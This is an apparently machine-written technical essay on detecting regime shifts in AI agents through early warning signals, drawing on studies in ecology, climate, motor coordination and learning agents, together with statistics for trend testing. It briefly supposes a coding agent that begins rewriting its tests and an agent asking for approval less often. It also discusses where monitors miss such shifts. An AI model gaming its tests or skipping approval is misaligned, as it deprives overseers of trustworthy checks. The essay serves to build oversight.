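Small learning programs more clearly have several stable states. Many of them use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action and updates that estimate after every experience. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 such agents on a 100 by 100 grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. Agents in neighbourhoods with a good reputation gave more weight to their neighbours' payoffs.

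The driver was the temptation to defect. Up to a temptation of 0.42, the whole population could learn to cooperate. At 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on the random starting conditions. At higher values, everyone defected. The system is therefore bistable and changes abruptly, like the lake. But cooperation spreads from small clusters and collapses when clusters break up. If the change begins locally, the average level of cooperation might show little slowing, for the same reason as in the landscape of plots.

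*Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (Lovett and Fu, 2026) describes a case in which what an observer sees depends on the choice of trace. Players choose positions along a line and compete for the resources spread along it, much as job seekers choose which skills to develop. When each player's influence reaches far, they all crowd into the middle. With three players, the crowd splits once the reach falls below about 0.71 times the standard deviation of the resources. The players first move apart gradually. At shorter reach they chase each other in cycles, and later settle with two together and one alone. Independent Q-learners went through the same sequence.

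Before the split, only the gaps between players recover more slowly. If all three players shift together, they return to the middle faster as the reach shrinks. The formulas of Lovett and Fu imply that as the reach falls from one standard deviation to 0.71, the recovery rate of the average position doubles, while that of the gaps falls to zero. An operator who tracked only the average would see its variance fall and conclude that the group was becoming more stable.

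Learning agents can also settle into oscillations. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled an institution that punishes rule-breaking based on old observations, as a company might if it reviewed its agents' logs a week late. A steady level of rule-breaking becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 1.57 times the recovery time the system would have with no delay. In simulations with 240 agents, those that reacted immediately to the current risk of punishment went into large swings in 96% of runs when the delay was eight steps or more. Q-learners did so in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, though only about 42% of their runs were stable even without a delay. Agents with fixed policies never went into large swings.

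Before such oscillations begin, disturbances die away in waves that last longer and longer. The variance rises as usual, but the autocorrelation approaches a value set by the length of the cycle instead of approaching 1. This value is 0.5 for a cycle of six steps and 0 for a cycle of four. An alarm that requires high autocorrelation would miss these cases.

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found oscillations of this kind when two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma gave more weight to future rewards. They also found long periods of cooperation that looked stable but were only a slow stage of learning. This cooperation ends because the agents keep learning, even if no driver changes, so a long record of unchanged behaviour does not prove that an agent is in a stable regime.

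### The collapse of output diversity

A language model retrained on its own output can start producing the same few things. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that critical slowing down cannot give early warning of this change. In their model, a system chooses among N options. Each round of feedback raises every option's probability to a power g, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and then mixes in a small share ε of novelty, spread evenly across the options. If g is above one, popular options gain probability. For a model retrained on its own samples, g is the inverse of the temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is.

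An even spread over all options is stable as long as g is below 1/(1 − ε). With 50 options and ε = 0.003, the threshold is 1.003, where entropy, a measure of diversity, drops from 3.9 to 1.2 in a single jump. Physicists call this a first-order transition, unlike a second-order transition, in which the state changes continuously. Truong and Truong conclude that variance and autocorrelation stay finite up to the threshold and give no warning.

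Their own stability calculation contradicts this. In it, each round multiplies a small deviation from the even spread by (1 − ε)g, which is the φ of the AR(1) process and reaches one exactly at the threshold. With small random disturbances of variance s², the deviation's variance would be 1.3s² at g = 0.5, 5.1s² at g = 0.9 and 39s² at g = 0.99. The signal remains if we measure entropy instead of the probabilities. Near the even spread, entropy depends on the squares of the deviations, so its autocorrelation is about φ², which also approaches one.

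The possibility of an early chance jump does not support the argument either, because the collapsed state does not exist in this model when g is one or less, and φ is at least 0.997 by the time that state appears. In experiments with a small neural network, Truong and Truong saw both states coexist from 97% of the threshold, where φ would be 0.97 if the network followed the model.

Recovery also slows before an abrupt transition if the material stays in its old phase until the energy valley holding it there disappears, at what Hagstrom and Levin call the spinodal point. *Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition* (2023) reports slowing in a material that switches abruptly between metal and insulator. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) trained neural networks to recognise approaching transitions in a simple model of a magnet. Networks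 trained on first-order (abrupt) transitions did about as well as those trained on second-order (continuous) ones.

Truong and Truong may still be right that an operator would get no warning, but for a different reason. They estimate that published retraining experiments, with temperatures between 0.7 and 0.9, started at 1.06 to 1.36 times the threshold. The systems were therefore already unstable when the records began, and diversity collapsed after five to nine rounds, leaving no slow approach to observe and hardly any data. The model's healthy state is also an even spread over all options. No useful language model has such a spread, so even a clear signal in the model might not carry over to a real one.

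### Agents that live near a critical point

Some systems operate close to a critical point all the time. In *Learning Criticality in an Embodied Boltzmann Machine*, Aguilera and Bedia (2017) trained ten simulated agents to operate this way. Each agent drove an underpowered car in a valley, using a network with six sensor units and six neurons. Training only increased the network's heat capacity and gave the agents no goal such as reaching the top. Heat capacity measures how strongly the network's activity responds when all its connections become slightly stronger or weaker, and it peaks near a critical point. Aguilera and Bedia then multiplied all the connections by a common factor. In six of the ten agents, the car switched between two patterns of driving at a connection strength close to the trained one.

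An agent like this should show slow recovery, high variance and high autocorrelation during normal work, so a threshold taken from another system would set off the alarm permanently. A further rise is also hard to detect. If the usual autocorrelation is 0.98, an estimate from 100 steps has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the remaining distance to one. A fall in the indicators might be more informative, since it would suggest that the agent had moved away from its usual operating point.

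It is unclear how many deployed agents are like this. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 networks trained to classify images and found that the more accurate ones tended to be closer to a critical point. They measured whether small signals grow or fade from layer to layer, but an agent's model runs through all its layers within a single step. The result therefore does not show how many steps an agent needs to recover from a misleading message. Measuring that requires the agent's own record during ordinary work.

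## What to record from the agent

An operator can log almost everything an agent does, but only some of it will show slower recovery. As the derivation showed, a measurement that mixes the slowing direction with stable ones may not show the slowing until very late. A measurement may also not pick up that direction at all, even if it tracks what is about to collapse.

### A collapse that the obvious variable misses

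In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) simulated a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. Juvenile prey compete with one another, and fewer of them mature when they are crowded. The driver is the predators' death rate. As it rises, more adult prey survive and breed, so the juveniles become more crowded. At a death rate of 0.553, the crowding becomes self-reinforcing. Juveniles accumulate, too few mature to feed the predators, and the predators die out.

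The simulation ran for 60,000 time units at each death rate, far more data than an operator would have. When the juveniles' death rate varied at random, the variation and autocorrelation of the juvenile population rose clearly before the collapse, but those of the predator population did not. When the adults' death rate varied instead, none of the three populations showed a warning, and autocorrelation fell in all three.

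This is because, in the model's equations, recovery at the bifurcation stops in only one direction. Along that direction, the number of predators changes by 0.09 for every change of 1 in the number of juveniles, and the number of adults does not change. Counting adults therefore misses the slowing, and counting predators picks up very little of it.

Whether a warning appears also depends on the source of the noise. Extra adults feed extra predators, which eat the adults down below their usual number before declining again. Over the whole swing, the surplus and shortage of adults cancel out, and so do their effects on the number of juveniles. The warning was also absent when the same random variation affected all three death rates at once. A rise in death rates kills more juveniles, but it also kills more predators, which leaves more adults to breed. In the equations, these two effects on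 the slowing direction nearly cancel, with opposite signs and sizes of 1.12 and 1.00.

Boerlijst and colleagues also found no warning in the prey populations of a more detailed model, and they expect weaker signals in systems with more variables. They point out that fisheries often monitor only older fish. In their main model, doing so would miss the only population that can show a warning.

The operator of an agent could easily make the same mistake. For the coding agent that may start rewriting its tests, the share of steps that change a test file is the obvious measure, but it is close to zero before the onset and so has little room to fluctuate. The slowing might appear in a less alarming behaviour, such as how many steps the agent takes to resume its usual work after a confusing error message.

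### Two fingers and one angle

Researchers of human movement had to solve this problem in the 1980s. Their basic experiment has become a classroom exercise, according to Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*. A person moves both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, so that one finger bends while the other straightens (anti-phase). As the person moves faster, the fingers switch at a critical rate to the in-phase pattern, in which they move towards and away from each other. If the person then slows down, the fingers stay in phase. People who start in phase do not switch at any speed.

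The two patterns differ in relative phase, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° in the in-phase pattern and 180° in the anti-phase pattern. The movement involves many muscles and joints, but most measurements of it would not distinguish the patterns, because each finger goes back and forth at the required rate before and after the switch.

Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988) summarise experiments they published in 1986 and 1987 in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*. As the switch approached, the relative phase fluctuated more and took longer to return to the anti-phase pattern after a small disturbance. Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000) describe the same findings as more frequent, larger and longer-lasting departures from anti-phase.

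A model with one variable accounts for both results. If φ is the relative phase, then

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ + noise

Here a and b are constants for a given speed, and b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Near the anti-phase pattern, the recovery rate λ is 4b − a, which reaches zero when b/a falls to 1/4. Near the in-phase pattern, λ is 4b + a, which stays positive. With the typical values Kelso and colleagues took from their experiments, a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second, the recovery time is 1 second in anti-phase and a third of a second in phase. Their value for the noise gives standard deviations of about 20° in anti-phase and 12° in phase.

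The switch is abrupt, but λ falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the bifurcation, so the variance grows as fast as it does near a transcritical bifurcation and faster than near a saddle-node. λ falls this way because the two fingers are interchangeable in the model, and this symmetry keeps the anti-phase state in place until it loses stability.

People can also resist the switch. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, analysed eight people as a metronome sped up from 1 to 3 beats per second. Five of them switched when told to let the pattern change. When told to maintain anti-phase, three of the five avoided the switch and two delayed it, but their relative phase fluctuated widely at the higher speeds. Everyone was told to let the pattern change first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.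 If an agent with a strict instruction behaves similarly, its variance could stay high for a long time without any change of regime.

Relative phase is a collective variable, a single quantity that describes how the parts of a system work together. Kelso, Ding and Schöner (1992), in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*, recommend looking for such variables at points where a pattern changes, because that is where one can clearly tell the patterns apart. A developer could do this with an agent by causing a behaviour change in a test environment and comparing the traces from before and after it.

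The developer would have to keep only the variables that differ between the two regimes and also recovered more slowly before the change. A variable can differ greatly between regimes and still give no warning, as the number of predators does in Boerlijst's model. This method needs at least one observed change, so it offers little help with a kind of change that nobody has seen yet.

### Candidate traces for an agent

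For a robot or a simulated vehicle, movements and sensor readings are the natural choice because they are continuous and plentiful. They can also be combined into measures such as relative phase. For a delivery robot that keeps clear of pedestrians, the distance to the nearest person divided by the robot's speed may be more useful than either number alone. But sensor readings also reflect the surroundings and can be a poor stand-in for what matters, as hive temperature is for the health of a bee colony.

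For most language-model agents, the simplest record of behaviour is how often they take a given action. These frequencies are easy to interpret but noisy. Suppose an agent asks for approval in an average of 95% of the cases where it should, and this tendency drifts up and down with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the operator calculates the share from 20 cases at a time, chance adds a standard deviation of almost 5 points, so only about a seventh of the measured variance comes from the tendency. If the tendency has an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one batch to the next, the measured shares have an autocorrelation of about 0.13.

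The variance of a frequency also depends on its level. If the agent gradually goes from asking in 95% of cases to 85%, the part of the variance due to chance grows by a factor of 2.7, even if recovery has not slowed. Both problems become smaller if the operator can record the probability that the model assigns to asking, rather than only whether it asks.

A text embedding, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can capture changes that nobody thought to measure. It also captures the subject of the text, which usually varies much more than the agent's manner. Ko and Geiping could correct for subject by subtracting the average for each of their 20 debate topics, but a deployed agent's tasks do not come from a fixed list. An embedding may also barely change when an important detail does, such as whether the agent had approval to delete a file. And if successive embeddings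 cover overlapping stretches of text, the overlap alone creates autocorrelation.

The last option is to record the model's internal activations. At each step, these form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A common way to find a useful direction in this space is to average the activations during each of two kinds of behaviour and subtract one average from the other. Projecting each new point onto that direction gives one number per step. This requires access to the activations, which developers have but most customers do not.

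Brain recordings provide a precedent for this. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) measured electrical activity on the scalp while people switched from moving off the beat to moving on it. Before the switch, the relative phase of both the movements and the brain signals fluctuated more and more. The transition was clearest at a few sites on the left and towards the front of the head, so the choice of recording site mattered inside the system as well.

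Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction, the Assistant Axis, that could be recorded to track changes of persona, the character a model presents. According to Ko and Geiping, models drift along this axis in long conversations, particularly when they discuss their own nature or talk with vulnerable users. Because the axis is already known, it doesn't have to be estimated from the short record of a single conversation.

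However, drift along the axis is a change in the average level, and it does not show that recovery slows in the same direction. The axis may also miss changes that don't affect the persona. For example, a coding agent could start rewriting its tests while staying just as polite.

### Tokens, actions, turns or episodes

A trace also needs a time step. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many tokens make up an action, several actions may make up a turn in a conversation, and an episode is one whole task. Any of these units can be the time step, and the right choice depends on how long the agent takes to recover.

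If x is the time step divided by the recovery time, the lag-one autocorrelation is e^(−x). For a record of fixed total length, the standard error of the estimated recovery rate is roughly proportional to √((e^(2x) − 1)/x). The table shows the practical effect.

| Time step as a share of the recovery time | Autocorrelation | Autocorrelation if the recovery time doubles | Error relative to continuous recording |
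|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.0 times |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 8 times |

A very short step between measurements picks up fast variation unrelated to the regime. From one token to the next, a language model's activations mostly reflect grammar and word choice. Without this variation, a very short step would in theory do no harm, because the larger number of measurements would make up for the smaller change in autocorrelation. A step between a fifth and a half of the recovery time avoids most of the variation and loses little precision.

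The finger experiments fit this range. At two movements per second, a cycle takes half a second, and the recovery time in anti-phase is about one second. Measuring the relative phase once per cycle would give an autocorrelation of 0.61, rising to 0.78 if the recovery time doubled. The equipment recorded the fingers 200 times per second, and at that rate the same slowing would raise the autocorrelation only from 0.995 to 0.9975.

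Suppose a coding agent needs ten actions to return to its usual work after a misleading error message, and each action uses about 300 tokens. The recovery time is 3,000 tokens, and the best interval between measurements is probably two to five actions. If a user steps in only once every 30 actions, one measurement per turn would miss almost all of the recovery. One measurement per episode would be useless if the agent's context and memory are wiped after each task, because nothing would carry a disturbance from one episode to the next.

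For the customer-service agent that a shop retrains every night, one night is the natural time step for tracking the training. The agent's weights do not change between retrainings, so an operator can average all of a day's disputes without losing information about the training. Clock time is a poor choice for most other agents. An agent that waits an hour for a reply has not recovered from anything in that hour, because its context has not changed.

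The recovery time is unknown at first, so the operator has to guess a step, estimate the recovery time and adjust the step to match. After that, the step should stay fixed, because changing it would change the autocorrelation even in a stable agent.

### From many dimensions to one

Embeddings and activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there is often no known direction to track, such as the Assistant Axis. The usual solution is principal component analysis. It starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measured quantity varies and how much each pair varies together. The leading principal component is the direction in which the record varies most, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is the variance along it. An operator can project the record onto this component and calculate the autocorrelation of the result, or use the largest eigenvalue as an indicator.

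Very close to a bifurcation, both methods work because the slowing direction has the largest variance. Before that, the leading component may point in a different direction. For example, a record might have two directions that at first recover equally fast. The stable one has a variance of 9 because it receives more noise, and the one that will slow down starts with a variance of 1. The noise in the two directions is slightly correlated, so their covariance starts at 1. The table shows how this record changes as the driver approaches a saddle-node bifurcation.

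| Share of the distance covered | Variance in the slowing direction | Largest eigenvalue | Angle of the leading component from the stable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 9.1 | 7° |
| 50% | 1.4 | 9.2 | 9° |
| 75% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 10° |
| 90% | 3.2 | 9.4 | 14° |
| 99% | 10 | 11.4 | 53° |

After 90% of the distance, the variance in the slowing direction has more than tripled, but the largest eigenvalue has risen by only 3%. The leading component has turned from 7° to 14°, so tracking its rotation gives a somewhat earlier sign. But with 100 independent measurements, the angle is uncertain by 4° or 5°, so a 7° turn is hard to detect. The leading component also turns when an agent switches to a different kind of task.

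Looking for the direction with the highest autocorrelation, instead of the highest variance, works better for this purpose. In the same example, with a time step equal to the initial recovery time, the highest autocorrelation in any direction rises from 0.37 to 0.74 when the driver has covered 90% of the distance.

Both searches need many more replies than the embedding has dimensions. Suppose an operator has 100 independent replies, embedded in 384 coordinates that all have the same true variance. By chance alone, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix will be almost nine times that variance. A slowing direction would need about three times the variance of the others before the leading component began to point towards it. The problem is less severe in real embeddings, which have fewer effective dimensions. A search for high autocorrelation can go wrong in the same way, because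 when there are more coordinates than replies, some combination of coordinates will look very slow in any record.

It is therefore safer to find the direction in a large set of earlier runs and keep it fixed while the agent works. Ko and Geiping did something similar. They calculated the principal components only from debates between copies of the same model, then plotted the debates between different models on the same axes.

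### Watching part of the system

Operators can rarely record everything, especially in a large group of agents. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, tested how much can be learned from observing a few members of a group. They simulated nine networks of 43 to 217 oscillators, each of which rotates at its own speed and is pulled towards the phases of its neighbours. As the pull strengthens, the oscillators begin to move together. An automatic detector raised an alarm when a signal's growth accelerated.

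When all the oscillators were observed, the detector anticipated the transition in every run, whichever of three signals it used. When only three to five were observed, its success depended heavily on the signal. Using the variance of the synchrony among the observed oscillators, it anticipated the transition in at most 5% of runs, probably because a few oscillators drift in and out of step by chance long before the transition. The success of a second signal, the variance of each oscillator around its own steady rotation, averaged over those observed, depended on which oscillators Kato and Masuda observed.

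| Oscillators in view (three to five) | Runs in which the second signal gave a warning |
|---|---|
| The least connected | 35% |
| Chosen at random | 82% |
| Those that varied most at half the critical pull | 88% |
| The most connected | 91% |
| Those that varied most at 90% of the critical pull | 100% |

For a group of agents, this suggests recording how much each agent varies around its own usual behaviour, not only how well a few of them agree. Choosing the best agents to record requires observing the whole group shortly before a transition, but the most connected agents work almost as well and are easier to identify. All of the simulated runs were approaching a transition, so Kato and Masuda could not measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

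Recording just one neuron can reveal a lot about the network it belongs to. Under certain conditions, the behaviour of a whole system can be reconstructed from successive values of one variable, because each variable contains information about the others. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tried this on small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. They trained the networks to trace a figure eight, recorded one neuron in each, and used that record to estimate how many independent quantities were needed to describe the motion. The estimate was close to one, as it should be for a repeating loop, and the full state of each network did return to nearly the same point on every cycle.

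The same experiments show that recordings from one neuron can be misleading. In one trained network, the neuron gave the expected value of about one, but disturbances in another direction died away so slowly that Karlov and Kravatskiy could not establish that the loop was stable. In a related test with networks that produced several tones at once, one neuron gave nearly the same estimate for three independent tones as for four. These networks also ran without outside input. An agent built on a language model receives new input at every step and usually picks its words partly at random, so a recording from one of its neurons would probably be much less informative.

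## How to compute the indicators and test for a trend

An operator who has one number per time step still has to decide whether the variance and autocorrelation of that series are rising. Most studies follow a procedure that Dakos and colleagues used in 2008 on records of past climate. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure step by step and applies it to a simulated plant population under increasing grazing. The grazing rate rose over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970.

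### From trace to trend

The first step is to prepare the record. When researchers study a past shift, they end the record just before it, because the jump would dominate both indicators. The measurements also need even spacing, but filling gaps by interpolation makes neighbouring values more alike and so creates autocorrelation. If an agent's log has missing steps, it is safer to leave the gaps and use only the pairs of neighbouring measurements that exist.

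The second step removes the slow trend, because any drift in the level would raise both indicators even if recovery had not slowed. The usual method is to subtract a smooth curve from the record, which leaves the fluctuations. A Gaussian smoother produces this curve by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The bandwidth sets how many neighbours count, and was a tenth of the record in the grazing example. If it is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations, so subtracting it removes them as well. Some narrow bandwidths turned the rise in the population's standard deviation into a fall. A bandwidth that is too wide leaves part of the drift in.

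Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) tested how much these choices matter in real records in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*. In an Antarctic ice core with 513 data points, autocorrelation rose before the end of the last ice age at bandwidths up to 70 but fell at longer ones. They could rule out the longer bandwidths because the smooth curve visibly missed the trend. But detrended fluctuation analysis, a second measure of memory, fell in the same record over a range of window lengths. In a Greenland core with only 132 points, autocorrelation rose or fell depending on the settings. In a tropical sediment record with 2,111 points, it rose at nearly all settings.

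A smoother normally uses values on both sides of each point, but a live monitor has no later values. When testing the method on old agent runs, an operator should cut each run at the moment of the supposed alarm before smoothing it. Otherwise, data from after the alarm affects the result.

Some traces also follow a regular cycle, such as busy and quiet hours each day. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, simulated a system that a periodic force pushes back and forth between two states. As the force weakens, the jumps between states eventually stop. They computed variance and autocorrelation between jumps and tracked both from cycle to cycle, but the timing of the jumps gave a stronger warning. The jumps drifted towards the peak of the force, and their timing became less regular. If an agent switches to shorter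 replies every busy evening, the time of the switch might be worth recording.

The third step is to compute the indicators in a rolling window, a stretch of fixed length that moves along the record. A common window length is half the record, or 485 points in the grazing example. Longer windows give steadier estimates but react more slowly, because each estimate describes the system as it was about half a window ago. With sampling every three days, the thirty-day windows in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* held only ten observations and often produced unexpected downward trends. A live record keeps growing, so an operator should set the window length in advance as a number of measurements, not as a fraction of the record.

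The fourth step is to summarise the trend with Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of windows, tau is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It is 1 if the indicator always rises, −1 if it always falls and close to 0 if there is no overall trend. For autocorrelation in the grazing example, tau was 0.94. Because tau uses only the order of the values, a steady rise from 0.50 to 0.51 gives the same tau as one from 0.5 to 0.9, so the size of the change has to be reported separately.

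Dakos and colleagues repeated the calculation with windows from 25% to 75% of the record and bandwidths from 5 to 200 points to check that the trend did not depend on their settings. Autocorrelation rose with every combination. An operator should likewise report the results for all combinations, because picking the one with the largest tau would make almost any record look alarming.

### Why an ordinary p-value misleads

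A stable system can also produce a high tau by chance. If the n values of an indicator were independent, tau would average zero, with variance

var(τ) = 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))

A record of 970 measurements with windows of 485 gives 486 values. The formula then gives tau a standard deviation of 0.03, so any tau beyond ±0.06 would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test.

Neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 measurements. Each step replaces only one measurement, so the variance changes by a small random amount. Even in a stable system, the variance therefore wanders like a random walk, and random walks often drift in one direction for a long time. For a random walk, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is √(17/72), or about 0.49, which is 16 times the figure for independent estimates. About nine in ten stable records would show a "significant" trend, half of them upwards.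 The record contains only two independent estimates of the variance, one from each half.

Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured how window length affects tau in 400 simulated records of a harvested population whose harvesting rate never changed. A tau value that was higher than those of 90% of the records when the window was 5% of the record was higher than those of only 60% when the window was 50%. A tau therefore means little unless the reader knows the window length.

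The standard solution is to compare the observed tau with those of surrogate series, which are artificial records with similar fluctuations but no approaching shift. Dakos and colleagues fitted the detrended data with a linear model in which each value depends, through constant coefficients, on a few earlier values and random shocks. They used the model to generate 1,000 surrogates of the same length and calculated tau for each with the same windows. The p-value is the share of surrogates whose tau is at least as high as the observed one. For autocorrelation, the p-value was at most 0.001 at their main settings and below 0.025 at all the others. For the standard deviation, it was 0.073 at the main settings, even though the population was about to collapse.

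Chen and colleagues recommend a faster alternative, the modified Mann-Kendall test, which corrects the formula for the correlation between successive values of the indicator. In their simulations, it gave nearly the same spread of tau as the surrogates. Moving the window further at each step also helps. With 1,200 measurements and windows of 120, the ordinary formula worked when the window moved 50 or 100 measurements at a time, but not when it moved 10 or 20. However, larger moves delay any warning.

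A p-value of 0.001 means that a stable linear process would rarely produce such a trend, not that a shift is 99.9% likely. Other explanations remain possible, including noise that grows stronger over time. Boettiger and Hastings pointed out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that proposed methods hardly ever came with error rates. Their own test, as Chen and colleagues describe it, compares two models of a system near a saddle-node, one with a constant driver and one with a changing driver, and simulates both to check whether the data are sufficient to distinguish them.

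Operators can run many copies of an agent on similar work under steady conditions and calculate tau for each, which ecologists usually can't do with the systems they study. These runs show how often a stable agent produces a high tau, without any assumption of a linear process. If the operator searches over several windows or bandwidths, the stable runs or surrogates must go through the same search.

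### How much data an agent has to produce

For an AR(1) process, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation φ is about

√((1 − φ²)/n)

where n is the number of measurements in the window. Suppose φ rises from 0.5 in one window to 0.7 in a later window that does not overlap with it. With 50 measurements in each, the two standard errors are 0.12 and 0.10, and the standard error of the difference is 0.16. The rise of 0.2 is then only 1.3 standard errors. With 200 measurements in each window, it is 2.5.

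This rise means the recovery time has almost doubled, from about 7 actions to 14 if an operator takes one measurement every five actions. The table shows how clearly the two indicators would reveal the change, assuming the noise stays constant. The chance of detection is for a one-sided test of autocorrelation at the 5% level.

| Measurements per window | Rise in autocorrelation, in standard errors | Rise in variance (log scale), in standard errors | Chance of detection | Actions needed for two windows |
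|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 35% | 500 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 55% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 81% | 2,000 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 99% | 5,000 |

Few agents take 2,000 actions on a single job. The shop's customer-service agent provides only one measurement per night of retraining, so filling two windows of 200 measurements would take more than a year.

The driver must also approach the bifurcation slowly enough for the second window to fill before the shift happens. Near a saddle-node, the recovery time doubles only after the driver has covered three quarters of the distance to the bifurcation. If the second window of 200 measurements is centred on that point, it ends 500 actions later, so the last quarter of the approach must take more than 500 actions. At a constant speed, the whole approach must then take more than 2,000 actions.

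A record that covers only the early part of the approach to a threshold may need many observations to show a trend. Chen and colleagues also simulated 400 populations whose harvesting rate rose a quarter of the way from its starting point to the threshold. With at least 2,000 observations, tau was mostly positive. When they kept 200 or fewer from the same period, positive and negative values were almost equally common, as in a stable system.

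Pooling measurements from several copies of an agent can make up for short runs. Twenty copies that each work for ten turns provide about 200 measurements. The operator should subtract the average across copies at each turn, not each run's own average. Subtracting a run's own average removes much of the slow fluctuation too, which lowers the estimated autocorrelation by roughly (1 + 3φ)/n, or 0.25 when φ is 0.5 and n is 10 turns. Pooling works only if the copies have the same usual level of behaviour and approach the change at about the same pace. It can show that a type of task tends to weaken a habit, but it provides little information about any one agent.

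Another option is to fit a model whose coefficients change over time, which needs no window. Dakos and colleagues fitted such an AR(1) model to the grazing data and found a clear rise in its coefficient, with a tau of 0.74. The model estimates measurement error separately, which would help with an agent's action frequencies, where counting only 20 cases at a time can hide most of the autocorrelation. A version with three coefficients gave a tau of only 0.16, so more complicated models are not necessarily better.

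### Forecasts from variance alone

Masuda uses variance to distinguish an approaching bifurcation from an ordinary upward trend. The method measures variance at successive values of the driver, then fits a straight line and a curve that rises to infinity at a value the driver has not yet reached. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better than the line three times in a row. The driver value where the curve becomes infinite is the forecast of the bifurcation.

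In 100 simulated runs of each of several systems, the method detected 93% to 100% of the approaching bifurcations. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a bifurcation. In one of those two, growing noise alone produced an average tau of 0.87, higher than in any of the systems with a bifurcation, where the averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. Ranking the systems by tau alone would therefore have placed one without a bifurcation at the highest risk.

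The forecasts of where the bifurcation would occur were much less reliable. With white noise, between 21% and 91% of them, depending on the system, were within a tenth of the driver's total range of the true location. When the alarm came early, the forecast tended to place the bifurcation too close. The method also used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 driver values, or up to 5,000 in total. For the coding agent measured every five actions, 5,000 measurements would take 25,000 actions.

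### Classifiers trained on past or simulated shifts

Researchers can train a neural network to recognise records that precede a shift, instead of deciding in advance which statistic should rise. They usually report the results as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen record from before a shift scores higher than a randomly chosen record not followed by one. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

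Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the past*, trained classifiers on past shifts in the same kind of system as the one being tested. They split the period before each shift in half, labelled the first half neutral and the second half pre-transition, and generated thousands of surrogate time series from each. They then tested the classifiers on 12 later shifts in sea sediments, ice cores and the building activity of Pueblo societies. Variance rose before nine of these shifts and autocorrelation before seven, while the classifiers' estimated probability of a shift rose before all 12. The classifiers had the highest AUC in four of six comparisons, tied with autocorrelation on chick heart cells, and had a lower AUC than autocorrelation on one sediment core.

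The neutral examples all came from records that ended in a shift, so the classifiers learned to distinguish the early part of such a record from the late part. That is easier than distinguishing a system approaching a shift from one that will stay stable. Such surrogates also preserve little beyond the distribution of values and the correlations between them. The classifiers probably outperform the classic indicators because they use correlations over longer gaps, which lag-one autocorrelation ignores. A developer who can repeatedly provoke the same change in test agents could train a classifier on real runs, including runs in which nothing changes.

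Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues trained a model called TipPFN on about 3.7 million simulated tasks (*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, 2026). TipPFN can adapt to a few example runs from the system being studied without further training, which is known as in-context learning. It then estimates how far the driver is from the bifurcation. The table compares its AUC with the AUCs of the variance trend and of a classifier that Bury and colleagues trained on simulated bifurcations in 2021.

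| Test data | Trend in variance | Bury's classifier | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated saddle-node | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Simulated harvesting | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Simulated Atlantic circulation, slow driver | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Simulated Atlantic circulation, fast driver | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Extinction of water fleas in an experiment | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
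| Instability in a combustion-type experiment | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

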